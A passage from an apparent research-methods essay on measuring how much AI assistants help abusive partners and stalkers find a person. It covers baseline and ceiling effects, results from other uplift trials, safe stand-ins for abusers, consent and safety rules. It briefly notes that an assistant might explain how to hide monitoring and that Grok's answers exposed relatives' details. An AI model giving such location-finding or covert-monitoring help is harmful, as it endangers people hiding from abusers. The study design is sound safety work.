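Skill can also raise both *b* and *a*, but through different abilities. People who are good with search engines find more without AI, which leaves less for AI to add, while people who are good with AI get more out of the assistant. A study that rated its participants only as "skilled" or "unskilled" would mix an ability that tends to reduce uplift with one that tends to increase it.

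Paul may be strong in the first ability and weak in the second, while a teenager who asks a chatbot everything could be the opposite.

*Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which people looked for datasets with an AI assistant. The researchers compared participants by their experience of searching for or working with data, and separately by their experience with AI. People with more AI experience wrote longer queries in an open-ended task and needed fewer queries in a guided one. These are differences in behaviour, and longer queries do not necessarily find more.

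People with little AI experience also rated the AI's performance higher, perhaps because they were pleasantly surprised. Asking participants how much the assistant helped them would therefore be a poor way to compare skilled and unskilled searchers.

### The ceiling effect in numbers

Groups with different baseline success rates can show different uplift even if AI helps them all equally, depending on how "equally" is defined. A group that already succeeds 90% of the time, for example, cannot gain 20 percentage points. Statisticians often avoid this problem by measuring the change in log-odds, which has no upper limit.

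The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% success rate gives odds of 1, and a 90% rate gives odds of 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, or ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a success rate of *p*. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and the success rate can approach 100% but never pass it.

Suppose three groups have baseline success rates of 5%, 50% and 90%, and AI adds 1.5 to the log-odds in each, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. In the first group, the odds rise from 5/95, or 0.053, to 0.236, so the success rate rises to 0.236 / 1.236 = 19%.

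| Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Ratio | Share of failures that AI removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 14 points | 3.8 | 15% |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 1.6 | 64% |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 1.1 | 76% |

AI raises every group's log-odds of success by the same amount, but which group benefits most depends on which of the last three columns is used. The middle group gains the most percentage points, the lowest group has the highest ratio of success rate with AI to success rate without it, and the highest group has the largest percentage drop in failures.

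If the 5% group are strangers and the 90% group are former partners, a report could truthfully say that AI nearly quadruples strangers' success rate and barely changes former partners'. But the last column matters more to a woman hiding from a former partner, because her chance of staying hidden falls from 10% to about 2%.

An increase of 1.5 is close to the 1.43 increase in log-odds that Zhang and colleagues measured. They report the result as a 4.16 gain in accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, about 3.5 times its starting level. If the novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have taken them to 81%, only 1.6 times their starting level. An odds ratio from one study therefore cannot predict uplift in another without the new group's baseline.

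AI may not add the same log-odds to every group, either. In the earlier model, where people turn to the assistant only after their own search fails, uplift is (1 − *b*) × *a*. If *a* were 30% for all three groups, their uplift would be about 29, 15 and 3 points. The lowest group would gain the most, rather than the middle group, which gained the most under a constant increase in log-odds. Researchers would need data from a real search task to tell which pattern is more accurate.

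The same issue affects claims that AI helps everyone equally. Hong and colleagues reported odds ratios when they checked whether AI's effect on cell culture varied with participants' background, but two groups with identical odds ratios can have very different uplift in percentage points.

### When a task is too easy or too hard

A task can also be so hard that few people in either arm succeed. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish the core laboratory tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also greatly underestimated how many people in the control arm would succeed at cell culture. Specialists made these errors about laboratory work even after consulting experts and running pilot tests, so a guess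 about how often strangers can find an address deserves little confidence.

Based on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, a property it calls "resolution". In the pilot, one of five control participants and three of five with AI finished a bacterial experiment on the first attempt. The researchers judged the task too easy to reveal uplift well, although they had helped volunteers who got stuck. They suggest making it harder by limiting the time or leaving out some of the materials.

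Making the task harder for former partners can make it less realistic. Researchers could lower Mark's baseline by removing the sister's street and the friends' names from his starting facts, but then he would no longer resemble a former partner. A shorter time limit would let him keep that knowledge, but real abusers may have months. If nine in ten stand-ins with a partner's knowledge find the target without AI, that high baseline may be accurate for partners. Researchers could then keep the task unchanged and measure how much time AI saves.

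### The task has to fit the searcher

Some tasks cannot show uplift for participants who already know the answer. A man who lives with his partner knows her address, so he would "find" it 100% of the time with or without AI, and the measured uplift would be zero however capable the AI is.

Suppose the task is to read the target's location from an account the couple shares, and the participant is a stranger with no login. An assistant that can only explain the account's screens will not get him in. Both arms fail every time, so the uplift is 0 − 0 = 0. In a table of results, this looks the same as the first man's zero, which arose because he already had what the task asked for.

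| Task | Partner living with the target | Former partner, after she has moved | Stranger with a first name and a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn her full name | Already knows it | Already knows it | Has to find it |
| Find her current address | Already knows it | Has to find it, with many leads | Has to find it, probably after her name |
| Learn where she is this afternoon | May see it in a shared account, or ask her | May still have a login, or may know an old routine | Has to find out who she is or where she goes |

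The choice of task could reverse the result. On the first task, only the stranger can benefit from AI. On the third, AI might help a partner more, by explaining what he can see through an account he is already logged in to. It might also explain how to keep such monitoring hidden, but a score based only on finding her location would not count that help.

The second task, finding someone who has moved, allows the most sensible comparison between the two men, but the size and even the direction of the difference in their uplift are hardest to predict there. Mark has more leads than Paul, but he may exhaust them without AI, and his girlfriend may have chosen her new home partly so that they wouldn't help him find her. The woman Paul is looking for is not hiding from him.

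Including people who already have the answer also lowers the average uplift. If one participant in five had lived with the target and gained nothing from AI, and AI added 20 points for everyone else, the average uplift would be 0.8 × 20 = 16 points.

A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues says that misuse studies have to restrict participants to a few routes to the goal, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. For example, a study that found no uplift in abusive partners' ability to locate an address would not show whether AI helps them monitor someone.

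### What trials in other fields show about skill

Many people expect AI to help unskilled people most. The best evidence for this comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents as an AI assistant was introduced in stages. This let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it, although the order in which agents got it was not random.

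Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and did better work, while the most experienced and skilled worked slightly faster but did slightly worse work. In the 2023 version of the paper, the average gain was 14%, with a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled workers and hardly any for experienced workers. That version also offers suggestive evidence that the assistant passed on the best agents' methods, which would explain why those agents had little to learn from it.

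Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that gains were largest on moderately rare problems, because the agents had little experience of them but the AI still had enough examples to learn from. In a search for a person, the equivalent would be facts the searcher lacks but the web contains. Mark already has many of those facts, and some of what he still lacks may be known only to her sister.

The biology trials recruited only novices, so they cannot show whether experts gain less. But Zhang and colleagues compare novices who had AI with experts who did not. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. On a virology test, the figures were 5%, 28% and 22%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%. AI evidently made up for much of the novices' missing training, though the experts had only 15 to 30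 minutes for each question.

The novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, presumably because its answers about biology were more reliable than their own. Mark, however, may have better information about his former girlfriend than any assistant has, so he might do better to follow its advice on how to search but overrule it when it is wrong about her.

In the physical laboratory, Hong and colleagues found no such jump in performance. When they combined all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants with AI got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, so scoring only complete success would have missed some of the benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because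 a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

The evidence about AI skill is thin. People who used the AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, which suggests that how much someone uses AI is a poor measure of their skill with it. The AI training everyone received beforehand may also have narrowed the differences the researchers were looking for.

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), novice and expert volunteers attempted a simulated cyberattack using only the internet, then a different one with an AI model. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with AI, but neither group's progress changed by more than chance could explain. Because everyone used AI second and on a different attack, practice or a harder attack could have masked a real effect. No novice completed the fourth phase in either condition, so that phase could not be used to measure uplift for them. The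 model is also more than two years old, so the result is mainly useful as a warning about this study design.

### Programmers who knew their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 developers who had worked on their own software projects for an average of five years. Each developer supplied a list of real tasks, such as fixing a bug. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of the 246 tasks, so every developer worked both with and without it. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

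The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. An abuser or stalker might misjudge an assistant in the same way, so people's own reports that AI helped them are weak evidence of uplift.

These developers combined general skill with unusual knowledge of one particular thing, so in one respect they resemble Mark. The particular knowledge may have mattered more in the trial, because AI slowed the developers down more on jobs they already knew well, and they reported that it failed to use their unwritten background knowledge. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. This looks like substitution, with added time spent checking answers they did not need. Becker and colleagues warn, however, that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about any one cause.

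The slowdown may not have lasted. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. In the table, a minus sign means jobs took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
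| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later ranges include zero, and METR calls the data only very weak evidence about the size of any change. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others from joining. The study therefore tended to miss the people and tasks AI helped most, so METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than measured.

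A reanalysis of the later data suggests that the effect also varied between jobs. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a discussion forum post, estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on jobs that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest of the 57 estimates for individual developers was 25%, which will partly reflect luck. The missing jobs affect this analysis as well.

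People who do all their searching through an AI assistant may decline to join a people-finding study if they might be assigned to the control arm, without AI, or may drop out once they are. They are the people most skilled at using AI, so without them the study would underestimate how useful AI is to people like them.

### How much of this applies to finding a person

The customer-service result probably applies best to search technique. Turning a vague clue into a useful query is a general skill that an assistant can supply to almost anyone. An unskilled searcher should therefore gain more from this help than a skilled one who starts with the same facts. This prediction applies to partners and strangers alike, because either may be unskilled.

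It also assumes that the person can use the assistant at all. Even the least skilled support agents were good enough with a computer to be hired. Some abusers may be well below that level, in which case the largest gain might go to people with moderate skill.

Feedback also differs. A programmer can run the code, and a support agent hears from the customer if the answer fails, but someone with a list of possible addresses may get no feedback until he goes to one of them. Wrong answers should therefore set back a stranger stalker more than most workers in these trials.

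People-finding happens mostly on a screen, so it resembles the tests by Zhang and colleagues more than the laboratory work. Waiting outside a house or following a car is physical, so the modest laboratory results may be a better guide there, though neither activity requires nearly as much dexterity as cell culture.

The effect of skill will also change as people get used to AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues distinguishes how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would use it after a few more years of practice. A trial measures the first, but people who make safety decisions often want to know the second.

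Comparing Mark with Paul would not separate these effects, because the two men differ in knowledge, access and skill at once. If Mark gained more, it could be because he can recognise wrong answers, because the assistant explained the old tablet to him, or because he was so poor at searching that any help made a difference. Separating these explanations would require participants with Mark's knowledge and Paul's skill, and others with Paul's knowledge and Mark's skill, with only some participants given the tablet.

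## Who can safely stand in for abusers and stalkers?

Real abusers combine a former partner's knowledge, access and motive. Courts and charities refer some of them to programmes that try to stop the abuse, so researchers know where to find them. But no researcher could defend asking such a man to search for his own former partner. He might find her address, whichever arm of the study he was in. Even if he failed, he would have had two hours of practice, perhaps with an AI tutor, and could try again at home.

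The woman would also have to consent. To ask her, researchers would have to tell her that her abuser was about to look for her, and she might respond by changing her number or locking him out of an account. *SoK* (Bellini, Tseng and colleagues), a review of 196 papers on people at high risk of digital attack, warns that such steps can provoke an abuser to retaliate. Running the search without telling her would be worse.

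Researchers could ask him to find a stranger instead. That would keep his former partner out of the experiment, but it would still teach him a method he could use on her. He would also know no more about the stranger than Paul would, so the study would no longer have a reason to recruit him.

### What researchers have asked abusers to do

*Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* (Bellini, 2024) pooled seven studies of 152 abusive partners in intervention programmes, which usually bring eight to twelve abusers together for regular sessions with trained facilitators. The researchers watched sessions, interviewed people and tried out tools meant to help abusers change. Bellini's doctoral thesis (2021) describes three such tools: an interactive story about seeing another person's point of view, a phone app for moments of crisis, and a way for two groups of perpetrators to support each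 other. Neither the studies nor the tools involved searching for anyone.

The researchers did not pay participants in any of the seven studies. They told participants that refusing to take part would not affect the help they received, and that confidentiality had limits if someone was at risk. Bellini left tool names and step-by-step instructions out of the paper, then asked two security experts and two programme representatives to check it for anything an abuser could use.

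Facilitators take similar care during sessions. In one exchange, a man starts explaining how he set up a home surveillance system to learn when his partner went out. The facilitator stops him and asks the group why it matters to know where a partner is. Bellini assembled the exchange from several participants' words to protect their identities. Practitioners worry that abusers will teach each other new methods, although Bellini notes that no study has shown that bringing abusers together increases the risk. The purpose of a live search task, however, would be to have participants practise a method.

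Interviews are safer but measure skill poorly. One man boasted that he could "control the direction of the Wi-Fi waves" in his home. Another said he had destroyed his partner's laptop once, then admitted in a later session to destroying several. Bellini heard most often about threatening or hurtful messages (56), destroyed devices (43) and monitoring (27), and suggests that abusers find these easier to admit to one another.

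Bellini and colleagues recount that they had wanted to study abusers' perspectives but were unsure how to approach them safely, so they studied online communities first. Forum posts, like those in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, show what abusers ask about, but researchers cannot randomly give AI to half of the people who wrote them.

Bellini and colleagues recommend choosing the least risky method that can still answer the question, which often means working with proxies. For a study of political activists, some of them interviewed members of the movement who lived abroad, where they were in less danger. Stand-ins for abusers are also proxies, but replacing the searcher solves only part of the problem because most of the danger in a search falls on the target. Researchers have few published models to copy. Of the 196 papers, 53 reported no digital-safety measures,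 and only 32 clearly explained what the researchers had done and why.

### A game in which students tracked each other

The closest precedent for a live search is *Stop Following Me!* (2024), in which Turk and Hutchings added tracking devices to a game run by the Assassins' Guild, a student society in Cambridge. Each player tries to "kill" three targets with harmless props such as a water pistol, and is hunted by three other players whose names they don't know. The trackers were coin-sized devices sold for finding lost keys and bags. Turk and Hutchings wanted to know how easily people could misuse the trackers, and whether the manufacturers' anti-stalking features would help the people being followed.

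Of the game's 372 players, 91 consented to be tracked. The researchers randomly chose 40 of them to receive a tracker that worked with their phone, and the other 51 agreed to remain possible targets. Everyone who consented knew that another player might track them during the eight-week game, but not who, when or with which device. This is a good compromise for a search study, because targets need to know about the tracking to consent to it but will behave differently if they know the exact hour.

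Several rules limited the harm:

- Players could track only others who had consented, and the researchers told them which of their targets had.
- They had to report where they had planted a tracker, and promise not to use it on people or on anyone else's belongings after the study.
- Each tracker had a label linking to an explanation of the study and instructions for disabling the device, in case it ended up in the wrong bag.
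- If a player withdrew, the researchers would delete their data, make sure that any tracker on them was returned, and tell the players hunting them.

Players earned four times the usual points for a kill if the tracker had been in place for at least four hours, but they planted only four trackers. Of the 19 tracker holders who answered the final survey, seven had tried to plant one and three had succeeded. One of the three used a tracker to find two targets, and the other two players were out of the game before their trackers helped them. Players said it was hard to get close to someone's belongings in public without being noticed, and one worried that onlookers would call the police.

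The game's results support the distinction between access and skill. Most of the players studied science or technology subjects and the devices were easy to use, but few players got one into a target's bag. A man who lives with his target could plant one while she slept. Turk and Hutchings likewise conclude that the devices are a greater threat in abusive homes than in the hands of strangers. The game therefore represents strangers better than partners.

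The study is more useful as a model for consent than for measurement. It had only four planted trackers, too few to compare groups, and did not involve AI. Players who were "killed" could not try again, which reduced the number of searches, so Turk and Hutchings suggest letting them return after a few hours. The targets also made little effort to protect themselves. Ten of the 19 survey respondents never checked for a tracker, though they knew someone might have planted one. A woman hiding from a violent husband would probably be more careful.

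Letting players keep their trackers as a reward for joining was questionable, because only their promise prevented later misuse. Researchers running a search study could not make participants forget what they had learned, but they could at least avoid sending them home with equipment, saved searches or transcripts of an assistant's advice.

### Four possible substitutes

A study could apply similar consent rules to searching instead of tracking. It would still need a substitute for the relationship between searcher and target, and there are four main candidates.

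| | Consenting friends or couples | Invented targets with fact sheets | Consenting targets in a simulated network | AI-simulated searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | A prize or curiosity | A prize | A prize | A written role |
| Persistence | Limited by the sessions | Limited by the sessions | Could last for weeks | Set by the researchers |
| Emotional knowledge | Real | Only what fits on the sheet | None, unless the pairs already know each other | Only what the role describes |
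| Shared access | Real, but risky to use | Needs a dummy account | A login inside the network | Needs a dummy account |
| A target who is hiding | Can act the part | Written into the story, but cannot react | Can hide and react | Depends on the target |

Only pairs who already know each other have emotional knowledge, such as what frightens the target and how she behaves when upset. Strangers could search for the same targets, as in the security-question experiment.

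A close friend usually knows where the target lives, so the researchers would need an address he doesn't know, such as a flat rented for the target to stay in for a week. A one-week stay leaves fewer traces than a real move, so finding the flat might be harder than finding someone's new home. A friend also has no grievance against the target. A prize can make him try harder for two hours, but it won't make him think constantly about where she is.

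Couples would know more about each other than friends do, and some would take part. Turk and Hutchings mention a journalist who tracked her husband for a day with several trackers, many of which he could not find. But some couples separate, and the study might have given a future abuser practice at finding the partner who left him. Former partners would resemble Mark most closely but carry the greatest risk, since a man who wants to find his ex has a strong reason to volunteer. Close friends seem the better choice unless researchers can show that their study needs couples.

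Inventing the target lets researchers control how much participants know about her at the start. Half the participants could get a sheet with only a first name and a photograph, and the other half a sheet that also gives the target's employer, her friends' names and her sister's street. Both groups have the same target, so any difference between the groups comes from the extra facts.

But a long sheet may exaggerate a partner's advantage. Mark has to work out that the sister's street matters, while a researcher who puts it on a one-page sheet has already picked it out for the participant. Adding irrelevant facts would make the sheet more realistic.

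A sheet can't provide access, however long it is, and even a password is useless without an account to open. To reproduce Mark's old tablet, researchers would have to set up a device with a dummy account and give it to some participants, regardless of which sheet they had.

Invented people also leave no traces on the web. If participants searched the open web for an invented name, they would find real people who shared it. Researchers would therefore have to write a collection of pages and restrict both arms and the AI assistant to searching it. These pages could easily be tidier than the real web, with fewer dead ends and contradictions.

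A simulated social network can give the target an online presence. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Simón and Wilson built one with AI-written profiles, more than 800 posts and simulated users that reply. The 262 participants each used a separate copy for at least five minutes. An AI model then guessed the personal traits of those who agreed to this, getting gender right for 78% and age group for 43%. Participants did not search for anyone, so the study shows only that such a network is practical to build.

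For a search study, consenting targets could use the network under assumed names for several weeks. They could block a searcher, open new accounts or ask friends to stop mentioning them, and the searcher could come back every evening. This is the best of the four for studying persistence and hiding, and it exposes nobody's real address. But it leaves out the rest of the web, including old news stories and public records that might help a searcher find a real person.

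A target should know the study's real purpose from the start, because refusing consent after someone has found her location cannot undo the discovery. Yu and colleagues first told their 262 participants only that they were trying out a new platform, and asked permission for the AI profiling afterwards. About one in six (44) did not give it. They could still prevent the profiling because it had not yet happened.

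AI-simulated searchers are the cheapest substitute. One language model would play a jealous former boyfriend who is bad with computers, and another would act as his assistant, so no human participant would learn how to find anyone. However, the searcher in the control arm would also be an AI, so the study could not measure how much AI helps people. A model playing an unskilled man might also type clumsy searches but interpret the results like an expert. Simulated searchers are more useful for rehearsals. Before recruiting anyone, researchers could use them to check whether a fact sheet gives away the answer or a search leads to a relative's home.

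Invented targets and close friends would make a good combination, since the friends' results would suggest how much the fact sheets leave out.

### Consent within a couple

If a study does recruit couples, each partner must be able to refuse without the other finding out. Bellini and colleagues warn that abusers may accompany victims to research sessions and influence what they say. When some of these researchers worked with low-income women in strongly patriarchal communities, they let each woman choose whether to speak alone, with other women, or with her husband or mother-in-law present, because excluding the family could also put her in danger.

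That flexibility suits an interview, but it would be a mistake in a study that has one person search for the other. In such a study, anyone the researchers cannot speak to alone should not take part. If the researchers routinely interview everyone separately, nobody has to ask for privacy.

A private refusal must also stay private afterwards. If researchers rejected only the couples in which someone had refused, each rejection would reveal a refusal. They can prevent this by also rejecting some willing couples at random. Suppose 200 couples apply and one person privately refuses in 10 of them. If the researchers also reject 40 of the other 190, 50 couples get the same letter, and only one letter in five results from a refusal. A suspicious man might still blame his wife, so the lottery reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The researchers should announce the lottery in advance and pay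 everyone for the interview, so that refusing costs nothing.

A target's decision to withdraw needs the same protection. In the Assassins' Guild study, if a player had withdrawn, the researchers would have told the player's hunters that the player had left the tracking study. That is reasonable among students playing a game, but in a couple it would tell the searcher that his partner had backed out. If researchers ended some searches early at random, they could stop one at the target's request without revealing why.

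Specialists in domestic abuse should do the screening, and they should rely mainly on what the target says. Many of the abusers in the seven studies did not see their behaviour as abuse. One man, asked about his harassing texts, said everyone had sent something nasty to a partner. Asking a searcher whether he is abusive would therefore miss men like him. It is better to ask the target specific questions, such as whether her partner checks her phone or whether she fears his reaction when she goes out. Some frightened people will still say everything is fine, which is another reason to prefer friends.

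### Safety during and after the search

Bellini and colleagues recommend that researchers write down before a study who might attack whom, the attackers' abilities and goals, how likely an attack is, and how much damage it would do. In a people-finding study, the participants belong on the list of possible attackers, because the study asks even honest volunteers to act like attackers.

A search for one person can also expose relatives and unrelated people, as Grok's answers to Futurism's journalists showed. The target's relatives and namesakes have not consented to take part in the study. In the Assassins' Guild game, one player was about to "stab" the wrong person when the tracker's alarm rang on someone nearby. That mistake would have been harmless, but a study participant who rings the wrong doorbell could frighten someone who has never heard of the study. Participants should therefore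 never contact or visit anyone, and should submit their answers only to the researchers. Choosing targets with rare names would protect namesakes, but it would also make the search easier.

Participants should search on the study's computers with a researcher watching, and leave their phones outside. The researcher can then stop them from copying an address or looking up someone else, such as an ex. Being watched will make some participants more cautious than a stalker who is alone, and they can keep searching only as long as the sessions last. Holding several sessions over a few weeks would help with the time limit.

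Before the search, the target should give the correct answer to an assessor who does not meet the searcher. The searcher should never learn whether he was right, and only the target should see what he found. Withholding the result from him makes the study only slightly less realistic, since a real stalker often cannot check an address without going there. The researchers should then delete the details and keep only the scores because, as Bellini and colleagues point out, a court can order them to hand over what they hold. If the target's address is a temporary flat, it soon stops being useful even if it leaks.

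Researchers need to write stopping rules before the first session. A session should end if the participant tries to contact someone, keeps investigating someone outside the study, or says something that suggests a real grievance against the target. The whole study should pause if a target reports unwanted contact. The researchers should also check on every target again some months later, in case a friendship or relationship has ended badly.

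Safety stops can also distort the measured uplift. If the assistant often finds relatives' addresses, researchers will have to stop more sessions in the AI arm than in the control arm, and excluding those sessions would undermine the random assignment. They should decide in advance how to score a stopped session, and report how many sessions they stopped in each arm.

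## Which participant profiles should an evaluation sample?

Consenting friends, or volunteers with fact sheets, could stand in for almost any kind of searcher. No study can include every kind, so researchers have to choose based on what they want to learn. They might want participants who resemble real searchers, the group that AI helps most, or the group whose extra successes would do the most harm.

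### The case for each aim

A representative sample is suited to estimating how many more targets people would find if a company released a model. Multiplying the average uplift by the number of searchers gives a rough estimate if the participants resemble those searchers. But nobody has counted the searchers. Official surveys count victims and don't record how well the stalkers search. A sample could therefore match the surveys' proportions of partners and strangers and still contain far too many students who are good with computers.

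Looking for the largest uplift makes sense for a company that wants to rule out a problem. If the group that AI helps most gains only two percentage points, no other group gains more, and the company doesn't need to know how common each group is. But researchers don't know in advance which group gains most. They can test several and pick the highest result, but it will usually be too high, because chance partly determines which group scores highest. If AI added exactly 20 points for each of four groups, with 95 people per arm in each group, the highest of the four measured results would average about 27 points. Researchers should therefore repeat the test on new participants from the highest-scoring group before relying on its result.

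A company deciding where to strengthen its safeguards would naturally choose participant profiles by how much harm each group could cause. A group that gains modest uplift may deserve the most attention if it is large or its members are violent. However, no trial can measure how bad each success would be. If researchers recruit according to their own view of severity, readers with a different view will find the results hard to use.

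### How the weights can reverse the ranking

Suppose 100 men are each searching for someone. Eighty are former partners of the person they are looking for, and AI raises their chance of success by 20 percentage points. The other 20 are strangers, and AI raises their chance by 30 points. AI helps each stranger more, but it adds more successes among the former partners (0.20 × 80 = 16) than among the strangers (0.30 × 20 = 6).

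The general calculation for each group is

added harm = searchers × targets per searcher × uplift × harm per success.

A change in any of these can put the strangers first. The table counts harm in units of one former partner's success.

| Assumption | Former partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| The example as given | 16 | 6 |
| 50 searchers of each kind | 10 | 15 |
| Each stranger looks for three women | 16 | 18 |
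| A stranger's success does three times as much harm | 16 | 18 |
| Each man makes four tries at one target | 8 | 11 |

The second row may be closer to reality than the first, since ex-partners and strangers stalked almost equal shares of victims in the American justice survey. But many of those stalkers never need to search for their victim's address.

Hypothetical success rates help explain the last row. Suppose AI raises a former partner's chance of success on a single try from 40% to 60%, and a stranger's from 10% to 40%. The former partner's chance of failing four times in a row falls from 0.6⁴ = 13% without AI to 0.4⁴ = 3% with it, an uplift of about 10 points. The stranger's falls from 0.9⁴ = 66% to 0.6⁴ = 13%, an uplift of 53 points. AI adds less for the former partner because four tries without it already give him an 87% chance of success, compared with 34% for the stranger. This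 calculation assumes that earlier failures don't affect later tries. A man who has used up his leads will do worse on later tries, so repeated tries probably change the uplift less than these figures suggest.

If AI also encouraged ten more strangers to start searching, and 40% of them succeeded, all four successes would be added harm. A trial that assigns everyone a search would miss that harm.

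The ranking depends on numbers that a trial doesn't supply, so it is better not to use them to decide whom to recruit. Researchers can recruit equally many participants for each profile, publish each profile's uplift, and apply the weights afterwards. With the weights in the example, the average uplift is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 points. A reader who thinks the two groups are equally common can recalculate the average as 25 points.

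### A study that set floors and ceilings

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest misuse studies so far. A team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights had 527 people write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only the internet. The team wanted participants who might become capable of such attacks with the model's help, so it set a minimum and a maximum for their prior knowledge.

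| Task | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in the field |
| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology or a related life science | An unfinished major or minor in the field |
| Radiological | One college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field, with relevant coursework |
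| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

Relevant work or hobby experience could also count toward the chemical and biological maximums. The team invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. It checked each registrant's background by hand and tried to give every group a similar mix of AI experience.

Gupta and colleagues excluded people below the minimum because such people could not act on the model's advice. They excluded people above the maximum because those people could already plan an attack and, they argue, would inflate the measured effect. The claim about inflation is doubtful because both arms of a randomised trial would contain experts, so their existing ability would largely cancel out. A ceiling effect could even lower the average uplift. The experts' existing ability is a stronger reason to exclude them, since companies' safety policies mostly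 concern whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, and a test on experts doesn't measure that.

Neither limit is easy to apply to people-finding. Acting on an address takes no scientific training, so a minimum should exclude only people who cannot use a browser or a chatbot. The nuclear task, the closest parallel, had no minimum because the main risk was smuggling, which no standard college course teaches.

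A limit on prior knowledge of the target would be a mistake, because it would exclude former partners, some of whom AI could still help. A limit on skill is easier to defend. Researchers could exclude people who trace others for a living but keep capable amateurs, since some abusers are network engineers.

In the study, only the radiological task met the team's test for material uplift. But the radiological participants had all studied radiation, while the nuclear participants needed no background, so part of the difference in results may come from the participants. To learn how knowledge changes uplift, researchers have to give the same task to people who know different amounts.

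### The smallest useful design

The minimum is two levels of prior knowledge crossed with two levels of search skill, which gives four profiles:

| | Low search skill | High search skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Low prior knowledge** | A café customer who knows only a waitress's first name | Paul, the database manager from the bookshop |
| **High prior knowledge** | Mark, whose girlfriend moved out three weeks ago | A network engineer whose wife has left him |

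Half the participants with each profile get AI and half don't, which makes eight groups, or cells. Everyone looks for the same set of consenting or invented targets.

Researchers can randomly assign the short or long fact sheet, but not search skill. Skilled searchers may also be younger or more patient than unskilled ones, so a difference in uplift between the two groups might have little to do with search skill.

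The design crosses search skill because it strongly affects how well people do without AI. Skill with AI matters too, but crossing it as well would double the number of cells. Measuring it and balancing it between the arms takes fewer resources. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring both AI skill and expertise in the task before assigning participants to arms. For studies with fewer than 500 people, it also recommends randomising in blocks. Researchers would group people with similar scores and, within each group, randomly assign two of every four, for example, to AI and the other two to the control arm.

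### Measuring skill and knowledge before the task

Job titles are a poor substitute for testing participants' expertise. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a study that recruited people by job. The researchers then decided that job was too coarse a guide to expertise, since a product manager, for example, may have trained as a data scientist. They used scores from a pre-task survey to separate experts from novices.

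A short test is practical. In a trial of AI-assisted courses, *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), participants spent ten minutes on a survey and a timed test of what they already knew before the lesson began. A people-finding study needs somewhat longer, because it has three skills to measure:

- **Online searching.** Participants answer harmless factual questions with an ordinary search engine, such as when a particular library opened, and researchers score accuracy and time.
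- **Security techniques.** Participants look at a dummy account and explain what it reveals and to whom. This matters most if the study includes access.
- **Using AI.** Everyone completes the same unrelated task with an assistant, including those who will later join the control arm. Researchers score the result, because hours of use are a weak guide to ability.

If researchers divide people into "low" and "high" groups at the middle score, two almost identical people can end up in different groups. Using only the top and bottom thirds gives a clearer contrast, but researchers would then have to test at least 1,140 people to get 760 participants. Researchers should choose the cut-offs before they see any search results, and keep the full scores so that others can try different cut-offs.

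Low-skill searchers will be hard to find on a campus. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most such studies will recruit college students, who are likely to be motivated and to know something about AI already. Recruiting AI company employees instead would be no better. McCaslin and colleagues warn that these employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people who know each other may share answers.

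With fact sheets, researchers know which facts each participant received, and a few questions after reading will show whether the participant took them in. To test a real friend of the target, researchers can have the target privately answer 20 questions about her life, such as where she works and which relatives she sees most, and then ask the friend the same questions. They should count wrong answers separately from "don't know", because a false belief can misdirect a search.

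This test can give participants hints. A friend who has just answered a question about the target's sister may decide to start with the sister. Mixing in questions about the target's favourite films and school subjects would make the useful ones less obvious. Both arms would get the same hints, so the comparison would remain fair, but the control arm might do better than it would have without the test.

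### What it costs

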